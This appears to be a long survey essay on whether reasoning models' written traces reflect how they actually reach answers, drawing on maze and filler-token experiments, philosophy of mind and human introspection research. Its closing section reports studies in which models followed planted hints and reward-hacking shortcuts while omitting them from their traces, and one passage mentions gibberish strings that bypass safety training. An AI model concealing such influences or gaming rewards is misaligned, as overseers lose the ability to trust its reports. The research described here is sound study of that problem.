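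GRPO raised accuracy whether validity rose, fell or stayed at zero. The fall in the random-wall network isn't just a result of its solving more mazes, because the share of all mazes on which it gave a right path after a valid trace also fell, from about 46 percent (0.562 × 0.811) to about 39 percent (0.891 × 0.434). In the loop-free network, that share rose from about 78 to 88 percent. In the network that had learned from half-swapped traces, accuracy rose from 61.8 to 87.9 percent while the valid share of traces before right answers fell from 81 to 74 percent. We would expect these results from a reward that doesn't depend on the trace.

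None of these results explains why a trace about another maze should help. Writing thousands of extra tokens may let the network do more computation before it outputs a path. Or the network may learn more during training, because the swapped traces contain far more material about grids and neighbouring cells than the bare paths do. The comparison with the network that had no traces can't separate these explanations.

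### Wrong traces and rows of dots

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe experiments on question answering with pretrained Llama and Qwen models. They broke questions into sub-problems that a program could check, then trained some models on correct traces followed by right answers and others on incorrect traces followed by right answers. The models trained on incorrect traces did better. Those trained on correct traces often wrote incorrect ones before right answers. The position paper gives no figures for this experiment. It also doesn't compare these models with models trained on answers alone, so the incorrect traces may have helped, or the models may have learned to ignore them.

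In a related study, the group asked people to rate different kinds of trace. Models trained to imitate R1's long, meandering traces were the most accurate, but people found those traces the least interpretable. Being hard to interpret doesn't make the traces meaningless, since a mathematician's rough notes may also help their author more than anyone else.

A row of dots is the extreme case of a trace without meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny network of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a string of digits, and three items counted as adding up to zero if the digits in every position had a sum ending in zero. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. With dots between the list and the answer, the network reached 100 percent accuracy. Without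 them, it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

To teach the network to use the dots, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dot examples with worked solutions that listed the sums of pairs, which a network can calculate all at once. When the worked solutions were closer to the way people reason, adapting to each problem and basing later steps on earlier results, the network did not learn to use the dots. So the experiment showed that dots can replace one kind of written working, but not that models would learn to use them from ordinary human text. The commercial models that others had tested by then, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without.

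There is also a theoretical limit on what dots can do. Language models of this kind, called transformers, pass every token through a fixed number of layers. Adding dots lets the network do more calculations side by side, but not a longer series of calculations that each need the previous result. Written tokens allow a longer series because they carry results from the end of one pass into the next. On standard assumptions, a long enough written trace therefore lets a transformer solve problems that no reasonable number of dots would, such as working out the final order of some objects after a long series of rearrangements.

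Larger models have since learned to use dots without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 chains of equations and told it to answer without written reasoning. Adding dots or similar filler raised its score from 31 to 61 percent. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on a task that combined a remembered fact with a sum, but scrambled numbers or letters helped about 10 percentage points less. Kimi K2.5, which its developer had trained to reason, improved as well. A large Qwen model benefited only slightly, and only on one kind of task.

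Brauer and colleagues tested whether the dots had any effect by copying the network's stored activity at the dots for one sum into the same positions for another. In 13 percent of cases, the model then gave the first sum's answer. The activity at a meaningless token can therefore carry information that the model uses later, so the argument about "aha" also has to consider the activity at that token, not only the word itself.

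With dots, however, the intermediate values in the equations formed in much the same order as when the model answered immediately, only spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it down. This suggests that a model can compute usefully over text that contains no reasoning, but that it computes differently when the text contains the steps.

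### Retrieval and useful additions to the prompt

If a trace doesn't work by setting out the reasoning, the objection must explain in some other way why it helps. The explanation in Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) is that models perform "approximate retrieval", which means rebuilding a likely continuation of a text word by word. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model mixes pieces of what it has learned, so it can produce new text but may also get facts wrong.

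Kambhampati's evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of them, but its score collapsed when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions. The disguised puzzles were logically the same, and ordinary planning programs solved them easily. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 relied on familiar wording. However, the test is several model generations old, and Kambhampati wrote before any reasoning models had appeared.

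He has since extended the idea to those models. In a 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he placed them between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace fills the model's context with text that makes a right answer easier to retrieve, as people sometimes mumble related words to jog their memory. He also argued that describing each step before giving the solution is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

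Recent successes make it less clear what the retrieval hypothesis rules out. An OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem when there was no published solution for it to retrieve. Kambhampati can answer that the model stitched familiar pieces together. Human proofs are also built largely from familiar pieces, however, and calling the process retrieval doesn't explain how the model found pieces that fit.

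Kambhampati and colleagues offer a more precise idea, which they call speculative. They suggest treating a trace as a learned addition to the prompt, chosen because it makes a right answer more likely:

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here T is the text of the task and PA, for "prompt augmentation", is the text added to it. LLM(x) is what the language model writes after x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves the task. In words, the model is more likely to solve the task with the addition than without it. Training has to find a function that supplies a suitable addition for each task and model, but the addition doesn't have to make sense to people. As support, the researchers point to strings of gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training when added to a request.

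The inequality also holds for ordinary reasoning. The running totals that Hanna and Corrado added to long sums satisfied it, and they presumably worked because they were correct. So the inequality describes what any useful trace achieves, but it doesn't show that the trace's meaning is incidental.

A trace might be unreadable and still carry information about the problem, like notes in a private shorthand. According to the theory of filler tokens, a transformer has to carry intermediate results forward when a problem has a long series of dependent steps, and dots can't do this. The argument from prompt additions shows at most that a trace needn't be in English. The swapped mazes seem to show that a trace needn't carry information about the problem, because traces about the wrong maze should contain almost nothing about the right one.

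### Is the training just filtered imitation?

The same group makes a related criticism of the learning method. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the whole response therefore amounts to a single choice, as if the model had picked it from a huge list of possible responses and learned only whether it was right. Reinforcement learning usually has to work out which of many actions led to the reward, and GRPO skips that step.

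The researchers start from the GRPO formula and remove the penalty for drifting from the reference model, a term that often has little effect. They also assume that no token's probability changes enough to reach the clipping limit. The advantage A is the same for every token in a response, so it can be moved outside the sum over tokens. The simplified formula raises the probability of every token in right responses and lowers the probability of every token in wrong ones. A simpler procedure, which the researchers call filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, does nearly the same thing. It samples responses, checks their answers, and trains the model to imitate the right ones and avoid the wrong ones.

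The two methods still differ, because GRPO gives a right response more weight when few attempts in its group succeed, while the simpler method always gives right and wrong responses equal weight.

GRPO and filtered imitation are equivalent only under the simplifying assumptions, but in practice their results were often close. On the school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected, Qwen3-8B reached 92.1 percent with GRPO and 91.5 percent with filtered imitation. The gap was wider for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, which reached 71.4 percent with GRPO, 65.9 percent with filtered imitation, and 53.6 percent when it imitated only the right responses. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, filtered imitation did better on MATH-500, at 49.4 percent compared with 34.0 percent for GRPO.

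Samineni and colleagues also give a mundane explanation for why traces grow during training. The version of GRPO they studied divides a response's advantage by its length. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore penalizes each token of a wrong response less when the response is longer. In their Countdown runs, wrong responses eventually became much longer and right ones only slightly longer. So the growth in R1-Zero's traces is weak evidence on its own that the model learned to think more.

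Other work supports the same view. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how reinforcement learning and supervised training alter a network's parameters, and finds the changes very similar. It also notes earlier findings that reinforcement learning generalises better, so similar parameter changes may not mean similar behaviour. In the conference abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni and colleagues criticise the popular way of setting up reinforcement learning for language models, but describe reinforcement learning itself as potentially a great tool for them.

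If this analysis is right, it weakens the claim that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason. But it doesn't show that the likeness to human reasoning plays no role, because a model that imitates its own successes depends heavily on the habits it picked up from human text.

### Empty traces and pretrained models

The Countdown study by Gandhi and colleagues is a problem for the strongest form of the objection. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as an example of reading human behaviours such as backtracking into traces, but Gandhi and colleagues also changed the traces and measured the effect. Training on traces with wrong solutions succeeded, as the objection implies it should. But if any consistent text were enough, the placeholder tokens should have helped Llama too, and they didn't. The experiment suggests that a trace can be useful for training even if its solution is wrong, but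 not if it has no content.

The placeholders may have failed because reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts, and identical rows of placeholders leave it nothing in the trace to select. Traces that try different combinations vary in ways that affect the answer. Pfau and colleagues also found that a network needs special training to use filler, which the Countdown model didn't get. The result therefore doesn't rule out a model solving Countdown with only placeholders in its trace.

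The great advantage of the maze networks is that a program can check every line they write. But they start from random values, so they lack the connections between words that a base model learns from human text, and the argument that training needs only a likeness relies on those connections. So although the maze experiments can show that a trace can help without being about the problem, they can't show that this is how traces help a pretrained model such as R1.

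Valmeekam and colleagues also tried a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and said that the results were largely consistent with the others. They trained it on 50,000 loop-free mazes with A* traces written out in English sentences. The untrained model solved about 1 percent of such mazes. Training with swapped traces raised this to 98.0 percent, but training on paths alone raised it to 99.7 percent, so the swapped traces added nothing. The researchers suggest that Qwen may already have known how to solve mazes and needed only to learn the answer format.

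Mazes with long corridors left more room for improvement. On these, the model scored 78.2 percent after training on paths alone, 76.6 percent with swapped traces and 99.3 percent with correct traces. When the model trained on correct traces solved one of these mazes, the trace it wrote was always valid. On the cave-like grids, both kinds of trace did worse than paths alone, and swapped traces did worst, with 38.1 percent compared with 61.5. These results are preliminary, but they reverse the most striking finding from the small networks. In the pretrained model, traces about the wrong maze were useless or harmful, and correct traces sometimes helped a great deal.

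Size can mislead in the other direction too. Tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 suggested that large models couldn't use filler, but later models could. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings about smaller, open models might not apply to the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI went further and dismissed some earlier criticisms as the result of a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

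### Wrong digits and broken order

A trace can go wrong in its individual steps or in the way they fit together, and the objection doesn't distinguish between these. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered the steps and the structure separately. They first used distillation, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ, an early reasoning model. They then repeated the training with damaged copies of the traces. The table gives the average score on four sets of mathematics problems.

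| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces, undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

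Kambhampati and colleagues cite this study, and the upper half of the table does support their case. The model learned almost as much from traces full of false arithmetic as from correct ones. It presumably knew how to calculate already and was learning how to organise a long solution. But performance collapsed when every digit was random. The small differences near the top mean little, because one of the four tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems.

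Disrupting the order of the steps did more harm. Shuffling them kept every step and familiar phrase but wiped out the benefit of training. The model still wrote long responses in the right tone, and more than 92 percent of them began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, the model might announce a "Case 2" without having mentioned a "Case 1", and it scored 12 points below the model that had received no such training. Each sentence in these traces sounded like reasoning, so sounding human was not enough for the training to help.

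This result doesn't directly contradict the maze experiments. In the mazes, each borrowed trace was a complete, orderly search of another maze, whereas Li and colleagues assembled each damaged trace from unrelated steps. They didn't test complete traces borrowed from other problems, so the harm could come from the lack of order, the lack of connection to the problem, or both. The shuffled traces suggest that order matters even when every step concerns the right problem, and Qwen3-8B's results on long corridors suggest that the connection matters too.

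Li and colleagues also trained their models by imitation, and reinforcement learning might tolerate different kinds of damage. Still, their results agree with the Countdown study. For pretrained models, the useful likeness seems to lie less in a human tone or correct individual steps than in how the steps are organised, with later steps using earlier results and corrections following mistakes.

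## The view that simulated reasoning is reasoning

Someone can accept that traces often misdescribe how a model reaches its answers and still hold that the model reasons. On this view, reasoning is defined by what it does, so any process that does the same thing is reasoning, whether in a brain or a computer. The weaker version of the view is that models reason, perhaps in their own way, and the stronger version is that they reason as people do.

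### Reasoning and human reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend the weaker claim. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be "purely behavioral". A reasoning model imitates a person thinking through a problem. If this leads it to try an approach, correct a mistake and reach a result it didn't have before, they count that as reasoning even if the model doesn't understand the subject.

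People who hold this view think humans often reason this way too. Children copy other people's reasoning before they grasp the principles, and adults use shortcuts they can't justify. For example, a pupil who has learned to divide fractions by flipping the second one and multiplying can get the right answers without knowing why the method works. A teacher might doubt that the pupil understood the problem but would hardly deny that the pupil had solved it.

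Kempt and Lavie also reject the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that string together likely words without understanding them. A reasoning model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, whereas a parrot gains no information from its own utterances.

Their conclusion is more cautious than their title. They regard the models' reasoning as fundamentally different from ours, and brittle, because the models lack common sense and experience of the things that words refer to. They would rather ask whether it is "human-level" than whether it is "human-like". They also consider whether a trace might express in words some symbol manipulation inside the network, which would bring models closer to traditional accounts of human reasoning, but they see little reason so far to believe that it does.

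Some critics reject even the weaker claim. Felin and Holweg, whom Kempt and Lavie discuss, argue that people reason from theories about causes, while a language model has only statistics about text and so can't strictly deduce anything. Kempt and Lavie reply that models can correct themselves, which suggests more ability than this account allows. A more direct reply is that a proof is valid if each line follows from earlier ones, however its author came up with the lines. If the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem deduced nothing, then "deduce" must describe what happens in a mind, and a system can establish new mathematics without deducing anything.

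Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, goes further than Kempt and Lavie by claiming that models both think and understand. But he denies that they have minds like ours, and he does not claim that they experience anything. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, the experience of what it is like to be someone, from access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. He argues that human thinking mostly depends on neither, and that current models can replicate the parts of access consciousness that thinking does need.

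Masley thinks it matters whether we say that AI "thinks", because people who say it can't really think often infer that it can't plan or discover anything new. He points out that nobody objects to saying that a forklift "lifts", although only people and animals once lifted things. In his view, human terms are misleading when they imply abilities that a machine lacks, but avoiding them can also lead people to overlook abilities it has.

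The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of the first danger in 1976, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes. A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what still needs proof. McDermott advised calling the part "G0034" instead and then trying to convince people that it carried out some aspect of understanding. Kempt and Lavie's claim does fairly well on this test, because they say what they mean by reasoning and people can check whether models do it.

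The stronger claim is harder to defend. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof was "reasoning like a human would". He had been asked whether the model used outside help such as Lean, a program that checks proofs, and he added that people don't use Lean when they reason. If he meant only that the model worked through the problem in its own trace without a proof checker, his statement is compatible with almost any computation inside the network. If he meant that the model used the same procedure as a mathematician, he was claiming something like Pylyshyn's strong equivalence. Neither a correct proof nor the rewritten summary of the trace that OpenAI released establishes that. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), by contrast, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think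 or reason like humans.

### Turing's game and Searle's room

Turing (1950) made the classic case for judging by behaviour in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing asked whether a computer could fool the interrogator about as often as a man pretending to be a woman would.

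Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might fail the imitation game because it thinks in a way "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. He therefore treated success as enough to show that a machine thinks, without claiming that every thinking machine would succeed.

The game measures resemblance to people, so a machine's score can improve as its reasoning gets worse. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

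Turing's main argument for relying on behaviour was that we already do so with each other. Nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts, so instead of arguing about whether others think, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This answers the objection that only a machine with thoughts and feelings could really think, and that its answers can't show whether it has them. Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, in which a teacher asks follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has only learned it by heart.

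By the late 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers claimed that computers already understood some ordinary language. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded by imagining himself as the computer. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him, by shape alone, which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions about them, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has followed the program perfectly but understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that no computer can understand anything merely by running a program.

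The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

This reply is based on functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the example of pain, which is roughly a state that injury tends to cause, that makes a creature believe something is wrong and want it to stop, and that leads to wincing or moaning. On this view, a Martian with no nerve cells would be in pain if it had such a state. Masley's *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* includes functionalism.

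A functionalist can therefore say that if Searle memorised the rules, his brain would have two largely separate sets of states, one for English and one for Chinese. It wouldn't be surprising if the English speaker couldn't tell what the Chinese symbols meant. Searle replied that this begs the question, since the only reason to believe that anything in him understands Chinese is that the answers come out right. But his own argument assumes that nothing in him can understand Chinese unless he does, so neither side has given the other a reason to change its mind.

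Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to think a simulation of understanding understands anything. One answer is that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A program that simulates someone dividing 100 by 5 and gets 20 has done the division. Searle said that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities" although it had no mental states. If reasoning is like calculation in this respect, his argument mostly doesn't affect Kempt and Lavie's claim, which doesn't require models to understand anything. Masley does claim that models understand, so he has to answer Searle's argument.

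### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that converses perfectly by a very simple process. Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process.

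Such a machine would give a sensible reply to anything, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever joke, one of the programmers had thought of it and written it down. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his games comes from the grandmasters.

The full list would be too long for anyone to build. Block supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was arguing against the idea that intelligence simply means the capacity to respond sensibly.

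Block's argument allows intelligent beings to work differently from people. He also imagined Martians who behave just like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His argument may rule out a few kinds of process while allowing many others. This supports distinguishing the weaker claim from the stronger one, since a model could reason as the Martians do without reasoning as we do.

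A functionalist can agree with Block about the table. Functionalism identifies mental states by their causes and effects, including their effects on one another, and the table has no beliefs or goals that combine to produce an answer. But Block's machine undermines one argument for functionalism, that an internal difference can't matter if it never affects behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critique of Block's paper, gives a more radical reply, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

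The table also exposes a weakness in Kempt and Lavie's definition. They call reasoning purely behavioural but also require it to come from one's *own* intellectual capacity. Block's machine fails that condition only because of how it produces its answers, so the definition includes a condition on the inner process, though a much looser one than similarity to human thought.

Language models can't be tables of this kind, because even a network with a trillion (10¹²) parameters couldn't store a separate reply for each of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. But Block thought that a smaller store of replies combined with a few tricks might match most people's conversation, since people get bored and misread things too. Critics suspect language models of something closer to this. For example, a table of 10,000 answers could handle problems like Jeff and Brad's for every whole-dollar total up to 1,000 and every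 whole-number ratio from one to ten. A system using that table would fail at a total of 1,001 dollars, where a system that divides would succeed. Testing a system on new problems can therefore reveal a partial table, but it could never reveal Block's complete one.

### What people can report about their own thinking

Masley argues in *AI and Folk Cartesianism* against the intuition that we know our own inner experience with complete certainty. Psychologists have tested narrower versions of that intuition by influencing people's decisions and then asking them to explain what they did.

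Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many such experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

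In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later named a brand of detergent. Learning pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across several such questions, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from about 10 to 20 percent, but the students almost never mentioned the words as a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson also described an older problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they usually found the solution within 45 seconds. Most didn't report the hint. They said the idea had just come to them or gave some other story about its origin.

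Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain themselves with general theories about why people do things. They found that outsiders who had only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Such an explanation can still be right if the theory is good.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence against any one person's explanation than it seems. Position affected the group's choices, but some people who chose the pair on the right would have chosen it anyway, and the figures don't show which ones. Choosing between identical stockings may also involve little reasoning to report.

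Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the first problem by secretly changing the outcomes of people's choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

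People noticed the switch at the time in only 13 percent of 354 such trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. The others explained a choice they hadn't made, and sometimes mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Their explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices.

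These experiments show that people can give a fluent, sincere account of a decision that doesn't describe how they made it. But in almost all of them, people gave their reasons afterward. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that thinking aloud during a task is much more reliable. They theorized that people can report what they are attending to, such as a partial sum, without changing the course of their thinking, though putting thoughts that aren't already verbal into words may slow them down. If an experimenter instead asks them why they did something, they have to work out an answer, which can change what they do or lead them to guess.

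If this theory is right, people who think aloud should perform about as well as people who work silently. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) tested this in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, which combined 94 comparisons involving nearly 3,500 people. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking did change performance, usually for the better. But an unchanged score doesn't prove that the report was complete. The people in Sternberg's memory experiment, for example, couldn't have reported a search that they never noticed.

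These findings suggest that people can often report intermediate results as they work, but are much less reliable about what caused those results or their choices. An unfaithful trace therefore doesn't by itself make a model unlike people. If a model gives a plausible reason for its answer and leaves out a hint that influenced it, it has done what most of Maier's participants did. A fair comparison also has to match the kind of report. Explanations given after the answer should be compared with the stocking and photograph experiments, while a trace written before the answer is closer to thinking aloud.

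Even the comparison with thinking aloud has a flaw. Thinking aloud barely affects people's performance, presumably because they would do the thinking anyway, but Cobbe and colleagues' model was roughly four times as accurate when it wrote out a solution before answering. A model's trace can therefore be part of how it reaches an answer, which a person's running commentary usually isn't. Working on paper may be the closer human counterpart.

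### Language and thought in the brain

Evidence from the brain suggests that people don't reason in words, so even a complete record of their inner speech might leave out much of the process. *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011), by Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher, reports a brain-scanning study. The researchers first located each person's language regions by finding areas that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then gave the same people other tasks, including arithmetic, holding information in memory and suppressing a habitual response. The language regions responded little or not at all to these tasks.

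Locating the regions separately in each person matters because their positions vary slightly from brain to brain. Averaging many people's scans can make neighbouring regions look like one, which may explain why earlier studies often found language and other kinds of thinking in the same area.

More advanced reasoning shows a similar separation. *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (2016), by Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene, reports brain scans of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields as they judged spoken statements. When the mathematicians thought about mathematical statements, they used areas involved in number and space, largely outside the language regions. This was true of algebra and analysis as well as geometry. They still received the problems through language, since the statements were spoken.

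Brain damage provides evidence of which areas a task needs, whereas brain scans show only which areas are active. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe language loss. The men couldn't reliably understand sentences in which word order determines who did what to whom, but they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and calculations with brackets.

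In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this kind of evidence and concluded that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought. Language may still help people think. The people in these studies had learned language and been taught mathematics, probably through a lot of talk and writing. Many also experience an inner voice, which might help them keep track of a plan even if most of their thinking doesn't happen in language.

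This evidence is a problem for the stronger claim and for any hope that a model could learn human thinking by copying human text. Richardson and colleagues pointed out that published writing leaves out abandoned attempts, but even a perfect recording of someone thinking aloud would leave out processes that the speaker never noticed or put into words. A model trained on text gets the products of those processes and has to connect one product to the next with some computation of its own.

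### Predicting people and thinking like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on text, however much, would not force that computation to resemble human thought. He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. The writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With large primes, factoring is far harder than multiplying.

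Ordinary writing contains less extreme cases, such as the results section of a scientific paper. Its author needed only to observe the result, whereas a model has to predict it. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if a system trained on this different and harder task ended up thinking as people do. His examples show that the two tasks differ, but not how often the difference matters. A model can predict most of a typical page correctly without factoring any numbers, and no training method requires it to succeed at the hardest predictions.

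Others draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of prediction. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, which for text written by people includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Jacob Andreas made a more limited case in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). A model trained on documents by many writers can predict better if it infers what the current writer believes and wants, because a writer with a mistaken belief will keep making statements that fit it. Andreas argued that models do this to some extent, even without labels showing who wrote each document.

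The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A model may need to represent what a writer believes without following the writer's own steps from those beliefs to a conclusion. A teacher who has marked hundreds of tests can predict that a pupil will forget to carry the one without forgetting it too. A model therefore tends to predict better when it has information about the thinker, but this doesn't settle how it stores and uses that information.

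How closely a model follows the thinker's steps may depend on how many of them are written down. To predict the final 80 in the contractor's solution about Jeff and Brad, a model can use any method that gives 80. Since the text has already stated that Brad gets 20 dollars, multiplying 20 by four, as the contractor did, may be the easiest method to learn. If a writer sees the answer at once and writes only "80", the text contains no steps to follow, and the model has to find its own method.

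## Whether models use the reasoning they write

When a model writes "20 × 4 = 80" and then answers 80, writing that line may have led to the answer, or the network may already have been set to answer 80 before it wrote the line.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Guangsheng Bao and colleagues, COLING 2025) describes how a question, a model's reasoning trace and its answer can be related. Ideally, the question shapes the trace, and the trace alone determines the answer. At the other extreme, the question determines the answer directly, and the trace is a by-product. Both routes can also operate at once. To distinguish these cases, Bao and colleagues altered the question and the trace separately and checked which changes affected the answer. The models often did not follow the ideal pattern.

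### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' traces did not mention biases planted in their prompts. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, shortened or altered traces to see whether the answers changed. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hints to test reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They asked each question with and without a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

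According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised the rate modestly at first, but it levelled off far below 100 percent.

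Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut that its developers didn't intend. Here the shortcut was following the hints. Training made the models follow them more often, but the models mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2 percent of the time. A model gains nothing from mentioning a hint if its reward depends only on the answer.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. Overall, 69.7 percent did, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to R1 may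 explain the difference.

A second scoring method gave 82.6 percent overall on the same traces. It accepted any trace that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table shows how much the choice of method changed the score for each kind of hint.

| Content of the hint | Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
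| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Almost every trace that gave the professor's suggested answer seems to have mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 classified only about half of these traces as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention a hint in passing and then argue independently for the hinted answer, so checking for mentions would score it differently from judging reliance.

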